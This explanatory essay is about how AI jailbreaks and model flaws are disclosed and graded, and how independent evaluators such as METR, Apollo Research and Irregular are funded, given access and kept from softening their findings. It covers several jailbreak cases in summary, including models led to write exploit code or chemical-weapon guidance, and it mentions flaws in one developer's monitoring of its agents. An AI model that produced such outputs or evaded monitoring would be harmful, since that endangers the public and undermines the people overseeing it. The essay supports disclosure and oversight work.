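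Sinha and colleagues recommend recording each class of AI flaw separately from its instances, as security databases do for software. For example, divergence would be a class, and ChatGPT's response to "poem" would be an instance of it. OpenAI could then close its entry for that instance while the entry for the class stayed open for the next developer's testers to see.

The comparison with Spectre is more useful for deciding how to respond to the weakness than for explaining its cause. Engineers know which processor feature causes Spectre, but Nasr and colleagues say researchers still need to find out why models diverge. Chips also stay in use for years, while a developer may replace a model within months. Replacing the model gives the developer an early chance to train the weakness out, but the new model may reintroduce an old flaw.

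Fixing a model can also block harmless requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Most software patches don't block legitimate work. A developer that announces a fix to a model should therefore report how often the attack still succeeds and how many more harmless requests are now blocked.

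Software vendors rarely decline to fix a reported flaw. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, vendors had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14, according to Schoen (2022). Nobody publishes a comparable count for jailbreaks.

Sinha and colleagues say that unfixable AI flaws may need longer disclosure periods and more coordination, whereas Silvanovich wants vendors to fix software flaws faster. The right disclosure period depends largely on where the model runs. If the developer runs it on its own servers, a new filter protects every user at once without anyone installing an update, and attackers have no patch to analyze. Anthropic had its new filter ready within 18 days of the government's intervention, so a wait of a few weeks may be enough for a jailbreak of this kind.

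When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so a flaw in them is permanent. Delaying disclosure of the flaw gives companies that run the model time to add their own filters, but a criminal with a copy can run it without them.

If no fix is likely, delaying disclosure indefinitely leaves users relying on a model without knowing its weakness. Nasr and colleagues published partly to warn people against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards, which was useful even though the underlying problem remained. A set disclosure date also avoids an argument about whether the developer has done enough. Silvanovich says that deciding whether vendors have really fixed their bugs is becoming unmanageable for Project Zero. It is harder to decide whether a jailbreak has been fixed.

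### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

The Fable 5 case shows what can happen when there is no agreement on how severe a finding is. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. The Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related, less restricted model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

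Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor, but its comparison with other models is the kind of evidence that a severity scale should require. CVSS doesn't provide such a scale, because it rates software flaws and doesn't measure how much a model's answer helps an attacker.

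Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the last.

| What assessors score | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The model takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
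| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

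This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it makes a developer's score depend partly on its competitors' models. If five companies' models will all help with the same attack, each company can say that its jailbreak adds little. The scale also gives a technique zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the maximum if it is public. Publishing can therefore raise a jailbreak's level, which gives the developer an argument against disclosure. Assessors could avoid this by reporting the discoverability score separately.

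Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, welcome the draft but object that developers grade reports about their own models, often against rubrics nobody else can see. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to grade those reports low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose public rubrics and an appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

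### One jailbreak, several developers

When a company's software has a flaw, usually only that company needs to fix it, but a jailbreak may work on models from several developers because they train their models in similar ways and make similar mistakes. Axios reported in *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) that companies had no standard way to accept reports of AI flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that a researcher could still spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw.

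Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

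Google argues that problems with a model's content need long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the fix, a researcher can't explain a jailbreak method through a thumbs-down button.

OpenAI and Anthropic attach confidentiality agreements to their programmes for reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. An independent researcher who joins one of these programmes accepts the same duty of confidentiality as a hired tester, but may not be paid if the developer rejects the submission. It is also unclear whether the researcher may warn another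 developer whose model has the same weakness. Such confidentiality terms are increasingly common in bug bounties for ordinary software too, and security researchers have criticised them for undermining coordinated disclosure.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much better terms, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because of the government's intervention. It still shows that a developer can accept coordinated disclosure for at least one dangerous kind of jailbreak.

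*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 other researchers, proposed an industry-wide system for reporting AI flaws. It would start with a standard report template and rules for acting in good faith, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*. Developers would run disclosure programmes that protect researchers who follow the rules, and a shared system would pass reports on to everyone affected. The proposal covers biased or false output as well as security flaws. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West" because some people were posting jailbreaks on social media. The proposal was supported by HackerOne, which sells the kind of programme that developers would need.

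The most concrete result so far is the *FLARE-AI* website, which opened in July 2026. A reporter fills in six required fields, and up to 30 more if they apply, then chooses who should receive the report. The site uses the answers to suggest developers, coordinators and incident databases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the recipient can deal with the flaw directly or coordinate the response among the affected companies, much as CERT/CC does for software.

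Zhu and colleagues call the site a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it at launch. It can save a researcher the day of form-filling, but developers can still ignore the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that offers more to both researchers and developers. It would grade each jailbreak, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and give them a limited time to respond before it helped the researcher publish. Participating developers would fund rewards for researchers. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, so he has useful experience but also some stake in how this market develops.

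Telling everyone at once is risky because each extra recipient might leak a working jailbreak. CERT/CC shares unpublished flaws with trusted parties who can help fix them, sometimes including vendors whose products aren't vulnerable. An AI clearinghouse could start the same way. It would have to decide how to handle a small developer with a vulnerable model and poor security, which might need the warning most but also be the most likely to leak it.

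Companies that build products on someone else's model also need to know about flaws found in it. A hospital's chatbot may depend on a model whose developer has just learned of a serious jailbreak. One possible compromise, based on Project Zero's early notices, is for a coordinator to name the model and the date of the report without describing the method. The hospital could then switch off risky features or ask the developer what to do.

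### Reports that teach harm

A software flaw becomes less useful to criminals as people install the patch, and a jailbreak prompt becomes less useful once the developer blocks it. But if a red teamer publishes the model's instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, blocking the prompt doesn't make those instructions less useful, because people can follow them without the model.

A developer can guess that a responsible researcher won't publish a dangerous prompt or its output, even after a 90-day disclosure deadline. This weakens the researcher's bargaining position, so they need a threat they would be willing to carry out. They could announce that on a given date they will publish the model's name, the type of harm, its severity and the developer's response, but not the prompt or output. This would embarrass a slow developer without helping anyone cause the harm.

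CERT/CC took a similar approach in 2000 when it separated the description of a flaw from the exploit. The two are harder to separate for a jailbreak, because a sentence describing the general idea may be enough for a skilled person, or another model, to reconstruct the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay. For a broad technique with no fix, even that description may have to leave out how the jailbreak works.

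Some material shouldn't reach the developer through a reporting form. People using the *FLARE-AI* site indicate at the first step whether their report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs them to the authorities instead of accepting the images.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends deciding what to withhold from each audience. The developer may need the full details of a vulnerability. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive information under suitable controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to repeat the attack. If Calder's evaluator found a jailbreak that helps with network intrusion, it might divide the findings as follows.

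| Audience | What the evaluator shares |
| --- | --- |
| Calder | The prompts, full transcripts, filter scores and advice on what to block |
| A government institute and other affected developers | The method, the severity score, and enough examples to test their own models |
| The public | The claim tested, the model version, the number of attempts and successes, the severity, and whether the jailbreak still works |

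The public can't check the evaluator's claim that the withheld details are dangerous, so the government institute should be able to say whether it agrees.

### OpenAI's publication terms

A contract can override all of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outsiders who test its models before release. Few developers publish such terms.

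One agreement excerpt lets the outside assessor use its work for research and non-commercial publication if OpenAI first reviews the text and approves it in writing. The assessor may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, which includes unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the assessor created using them. The terms of the agreement are also confidential.

The definition of an unreleased model covers versions and snapshots that the public doesn't have when the assessor wants to publish. Suppose Calder used the same terms. Its evaluator tested the 3 March release candidate with the safeguards on, then tested the model's ability with them off. The public would never get the version without safeguards, and if Calder changed the candidate before release, the public wouldn't get the tested candidate either. Both sets of results could then stay confidential after the launch, although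 they might be the best evidence about the product.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, gives researchers more freedom. In non-commercial research, they may publish results from the generally available version without written approval. Except for trade secrets, other confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, by which time most of the models tested would be obsolete.

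OpenAI says that confidentiality agreements let it share things it would otherwise keep from outsiders, such as early versions of models, internal evaluation results and the models' reasoning. It says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and to check that they are factually accurate. It also says that it aims to enable publication, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review.

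These are reasonable grounds for a review. An evaluator can misunderstand an experiment or accidentally reveal a trade secret, and a developer that feared this might give evaluators only the public product, which would make the test worse. Accuracy is a weaker ground for a veto. When a vendor disagrees with CERT/CC, CERT/CC publishes its own assessment along with the vendor's statement. OpenAI could reply to a disputed report in the same way.

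OpenAI's terms fall between the two regimes in ordinary security work.

| Question | Hired penetration tester | Independent researcher | Assessor under OpenAI's excerpts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on publication? | The client | The researcher, usually after giving the vendor time | OpenAI, except for some research on released models |
| When does the silence end? | Often never | At the deadline | On approval, or in one excerpt after two years, apart from trade secrets |
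| Who else may learn of a flaw? | Whoever the client tells | Coordinators and other affected vendors | Those OpenAI permits, or those the law requires |

An assessor under these terms has a better chance of publishing than Northvale's testers do. Northvale's contract would normally forbid any publication, and few people would object, because Northvale would suffer much of the damage from ignoring the report. Even in penetration testing, secrecy has limits when the public has a strong interest in the result. For example, CHECK firms must be free to show their reports to the National Cyber Security Centre.

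With a frontier model, outsiders may suffer most of the damage, and the developer often cites the test publicly as evidence of safety. OpenAI says that outside assessments validate safety claims and increase transparency. Readers can give a favourable assessment full weight only if an unfavourable one would also have been published. The published reports show that OpenAI approves some work, but readers can't tell how much it refused or changed, because the refused drafts would be confidential. METR's 2026 review of the Hugging Face attack has the same problem to a lesser degree, because OpenAI could redact non-public information.

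The published excerpts also set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and have no general exception for warning a government or another developer about a danger. An assessor who found a jailbreak that worked on three companies' models might need OpenAI's permission to tell the other two.

Calder could protect its secrets with narrower terms. The contract might give it 30 days to ask the evaluator to remove specified trade secrets or dangerous details, after which the evaluator could publish the rest. Calder could attach a reply but not block the conclusions. The evaluator could tell a government institute about a severe danger at any time, and tell other affected developers after giving Calder a few days to respond. If Calder had something removed, the evaluator would state in the report what kind of information it was.

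### What a public report should contain

A right to publish is of limited use if the report leaves out what readers need to judge the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. STREAM does not cover red teaming, although many of its requirements would suit it too.

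Under STREAM, a report should first explain which threat the test concerns and what result would count as evidence for or against the dangerous capability. It should then give an example question and answer, the number of questions, and the grading method. If experts graded the answers, the report should state who they were and how often they agreed. If a model did, the report should describe the model and state whether anyone compared its grades with another grader's.

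The report should also identify the exact version tested, the safeguards in force, and how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities. It should give the number of runs, the uncertainty, and a comparison with human performance or an explanation of why there is none.

STREAM's last group of requirements is more unusual. Developers should describe what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they wrote this down before the test. They should report any notable disagreement about the results and predict how models will perform in the near future. They should disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release. Readers would probably trust the conclusions less if they learned that the staff had two days.

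When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer, but the body needs the time and expertise to check the details. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a careful account of a weak test could score well.

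ISED asks for much the same basic information, and also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. It explains why a score alone can mislead. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. ISED also advises keeping some test questions secret, because models may otherwise learn them in training. Secrecy makes the test harder for others to repeat, but later results could be meaningless if all the questions were published.

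A red-team report needs some information that a benchmark report doesn't. It should include the red teamers' instructions, the harms that the developer excluded, how much time and money the team spent, whether the team could adapt its attacks, and what the developer removed from the text. For each successful attack, the report should give the date the developer learned of it and what happened when the evaluator retried it after the fix. If the developer didn't allow a retest, the report should call the fix unverified.

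## Who pays the evaluator and who grants access

Northvale, the fictional bus company, chooses its own penetration tester, pays the fee and decides who sees the report. Most people would object if a restaurant had this control over its hygiene inspector. They tolerate it in penetration testing because the client usually meets the fifth condition behind the trade's norms, that whoever pays for the test loses if it misses something. If criminals get into the ticket website a month after a clean report, Northvale loses sales and has to explain itself to its customers, so it has good reason to want the tester to find any weaknesses first.

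Northvale can also replace a tester who flatters it. Many firms sell the same service, and a client can pay a second firm to look for flaws the first one missed. A tester who often misses flaws should therefore lose work eventually, although clients learn about a miss only when somebody else finds the flaw.

### Tests bought to satisfy someone else

Suppose a city council will renew Northvale's contract only if the company shows it a recent test report. Northvale still doesn't want a break-in, but it now also needs the report to keep its contract, and a cheap tester with a narrow scope serves that purpose best. Knowles and colleagues heard of British clients who behaved like this. The usual defence of client-paid testing is that the client wants to know about its weaknesses. Their interviews show that this isn't true of some clients, though not how common such clients are.

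The fifth condition also weakens when the losses fall on other people, as some did on the card-issuing banks after the theft at Target.

A frontier developer has something to lose from a bad test too. Anthropic, for example, had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks after the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. But most people who could be hurt by a misused model have no contract with the developer. The developer also cites outside tests in public as evidence of safety, which gives it a use for flattering results that Northvale normally lacks. It can therefore sincerely want testers to be blunt in private while preferring that their public findings be mild.

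Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an evaluation might mislead customers without any dishonesty. A developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, the firm agrees to a narrow scope, and the report is favourable. Customers may then take it as an endorsement of the whole system. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai is right about these omissions, but runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter definitions. Like the accord, an Illinois law leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. It will require large developers to commission their own independent audits from January 2028, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

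Developers have fewer suppliers to choose from than Northvale does. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of leading developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This scarcity gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power. However, under the practices the document describes, developers decide when to engage assessors and how deeply. A developer that dislikes all the available evaluators can often manage without one.

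### What evaluators depend on

Money is only one of the things an evaluator may need.

| What the evaluator needs | Who can withhold it | How it might affect findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees | The developer | The evaluator goes easy on a client to win the next contract |
| Free use of models | The developer | The evaluator drops tests that it couldn't afford to run at full price |
| Early or deep access | The developer | The evaluator avoids criticism that might cost it the next invitation |
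| Permission to publish | The developer | The evaluator leaves out whatever it expects the developer to refuse |
| Future jobs for its staff | The developer | Individuals avoid offending a possible employer |
| Investment | Investors | Managers protect sales to the developers they evaluate |

An evaluator can refuse fees and, with enough money, pay for its own use of the models. This can be expensive. The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits. Only the developer can grant early access, because no one else has the unreleased model. Whether an evaluator may publish depends on the contract, and OpenAI's published terms require its approval for much of what assessors write.

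OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models. Some decline, depending on what OpenAI calls their "organizational philosophy". OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

This promise rules out the crudest abuse, a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't cover who gets the next contract. Calder, the fictional developer, could pay its evaluator in full for a harsh report, hire a more lenient one the following year, and still keep the promise.

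### Where four evaluators stand

Of the four evaluators compared here, METR has the strictest published funding rules. It is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so no developer could bankrupt it by withdrawing a fee. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

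METR still uses what it calls significant free tokens from developers and depends on them for access. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

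Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. Outside its contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

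In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Its first intended customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so a developer could be buying Apollo's software while Apollo evaluates that developer's models. The rules published two months earlier cover grants and investments but not product sales. Apollo is keeping the product team separate from its researchers. It has also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first, although the other two directors could outvote that person.

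Irregular appears not to have published a comparable statement about its funding, and OpenAI doesn't identify the assessors who decline payment. As a commercial firm, Irregular probably depends on fees from the companies whose models it tests. Ordinary penetration testing firms also depend on client fees, but they have far more potential clients. Irregular waited for its customers' comments before publishing its account of the 2026 incidents. This may have been ordinary courtesy, but a firm with thousands of clients could more easily have refused.

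The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't need to charge fees. The institute argues that outside evaluations often get their legitimacy from independence and a lack of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. It also says that evaluations help developers by "acting as a constructive partner", but a partner that needs continued cooperation may hesitate to embarrass the developer. Public funding doesn't guarantee access either. In the GPT-5.5 test, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking OpenAI's final safeguards.

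### How dependence could soften findings

The argument that dependence softens findings has several premises, and the usual defences of evaluators answer some better than others.

An evaluator may depend on the developer for things the developer can withhold, such as fees and access. Refusing fees partly solves this problem, and donations to METR let it solve the financial part fairly well. But an evaluator that charges no fees can need access even more than a paid one does, because access makes its work useful and probably helps it attract staff and donors.

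The developer's control over payment and access can bias a report only if the developer also prefers a favourable one. Some of its staff won't, particularly those who have to fix the problems, and a company that expects to pay for a disaster should want a warning. People trust a penetration tester's client to want the truth for the same reason. But this mostly explains why a developer would want the truth in private, and the public sees only what the developer allows the evaluator to publish.

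Next, the evaluator has to expect to lose something if it criticizes the company. METR's experience with Anthropic is evidence against this. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR thought that a survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Three months later, METR staff began a larger assessment inside the company. METR has also published flaws that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

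These cases show that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep working with it. But they can't be used to estimate how often a developer quietly decides not to invite a critic, because such a decision produces no report. A developer that openly dismissed a well-known evaluator would attract attention, but few people would notice if a small firm's contract ended.

Finally, the evaluator needs to be able to soften a finding without anyone noticing. It can do this without falsifying a result, by accepting a narrow scope, stopping after the third failed jailbreak, or writing "limited evidence" instead of "some evidence". Defenders reply that an evaluator's reputation is its main asset, so being caught would ruin it. Reputation deters softening only if somebody can detect it, which is hard when the harm is rare and the transcripts are confidential. Reputation can also encourage softening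 if buyers are looking for leniency.

Nonprofit status is a weaker defence against softened findings than it may seem. Nobody at METR gets dividends from repeat business, which removes one motive, but a nonprofit's staff still have friends and careers, and its managers still want influence. Evaluators can also soften findings unintentionally, because they may find explanations more convincing when they like the people under review.

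### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some evidence on whether payment influences evaluators comes from finance. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the argument that payment influences ratings, but the two agencies may have differed in other ways.

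*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of the mechanism, an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm that the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, auditors already needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

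The system still worked badly. Plants in the comparison group that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably reported readings they hadn't taken.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new arrangement for two years and left the rest as they were.

| | Ordinary audits | New arrangement |
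| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | An independent engineering college repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

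To check whether the ordinary audits were honest, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the comparison plants near the end of the study, without warning the auditors. In 29% of cases, auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Ordinary auditors' readings had been 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The new arrangement raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of that gap. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

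Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They reported more truthfully about the plants that weren't paying them, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the whole result. In Gujarat, changing the incentives was enough to change what auditors reported, although earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

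The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement mattered most, because the treated plants received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also explain why the parts probably depend on each other. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a generous central fee with a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, rechecks alone would be a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

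### What changes with a handful of developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The most worrying result for AI evaluators is that the same audit firms behaved differently depending on who paid them and who checked their work. An evaluator's good character offers some reassurance, but the owners of those firms would presumably have vouched for their own character too. Certificates and a limit on repeat audits had not been enough to ensure reliable audits.

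The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost, and nobody has shown anything so crude among the evaluators of frontier models. If AI evaluators soften their findings, they probably do it through scope, effort and wording. There may be less of this softening to correct, and a recheck would miss more of it.

An evaluator with fewer clients also depends more on each one. A certified audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one plant lost a fifteenth of its work. An evaluator that divides its time equally among five developers would lose a fifth. Random assignment would also do less to separate evaluators from developers. With four qualified evaluators, a given evaluator and developer would both expect to be paired again about once every four rounds.

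Rechecks are harder to arrange for AI evaluations. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same procedure, usually within a couple of weeks. AI evaluators have no settled procedure for testing most dangerous capabilities, so two honest teams may disagree. A second team would also need the same model version and access, which only the developer can grant.

One advantage of a small market is that it might be feasible to recheck every important assessment, at least in part. If evaluators publish ten a year and someone rechecks only a random two, an evaluator who softened one of the ten would have an 80% chance of escaping notice. The rechecking team could rerun a sample of the tests from the logs, or give the evaluator a model with a planted flaw to see whether the evaluator finds it.

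Gujarat's law also put plants that failed to submit an audit at risk of closure and of losing their water and electricity, although about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. Most AI developers can turn an evaluator away without comparable consequences. A central pool would free Apollo Research or Irregular from relying on developers' fees, but METR would still rely on developers for access. Proposals to pool fees and assign evaluators to developers therefore also need a rule about access.

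### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 complicates both sides of this argument. METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic can't have entirely welcomed, but could not show readers most of the evidence for it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

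METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the published evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, that estimate fell to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

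METR compared its findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

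Anthropic's public wording described its central estimate accurately, but would have led many readers to imagine a lower number and less doubt. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator without access to the private version could hardly have made this criticism.

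That is good evidence that METR did not simply protect its host. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

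Anthropic said it had cut confidential material that might help competing developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how a leading company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should want to avoid that. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given deletion served. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, required less cutting. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That report dealt with the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies, a subject that may involve fewer valuable research secrets.

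The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts who saw the same data might have disagreed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because the science is too young for anyone simply to verify a company's claims. Cotra works at METR but wrote this in a personal capacity, six weeks before the assessment came out.

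Other forms of dependence turned up during the work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

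While the assessment was under way, Anthropic gave METR more access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that six METR staff got nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto is valuable, but the November assessment showed that a company can let an evaluator publish its conclusion and still remove most of the support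 for it.

Working from Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers also looks a lot like operational dependence, which Anthropic's definition rules out. The arrangement may be worthwhile, since an evaluator with more access can catch more, as METR did with the private report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

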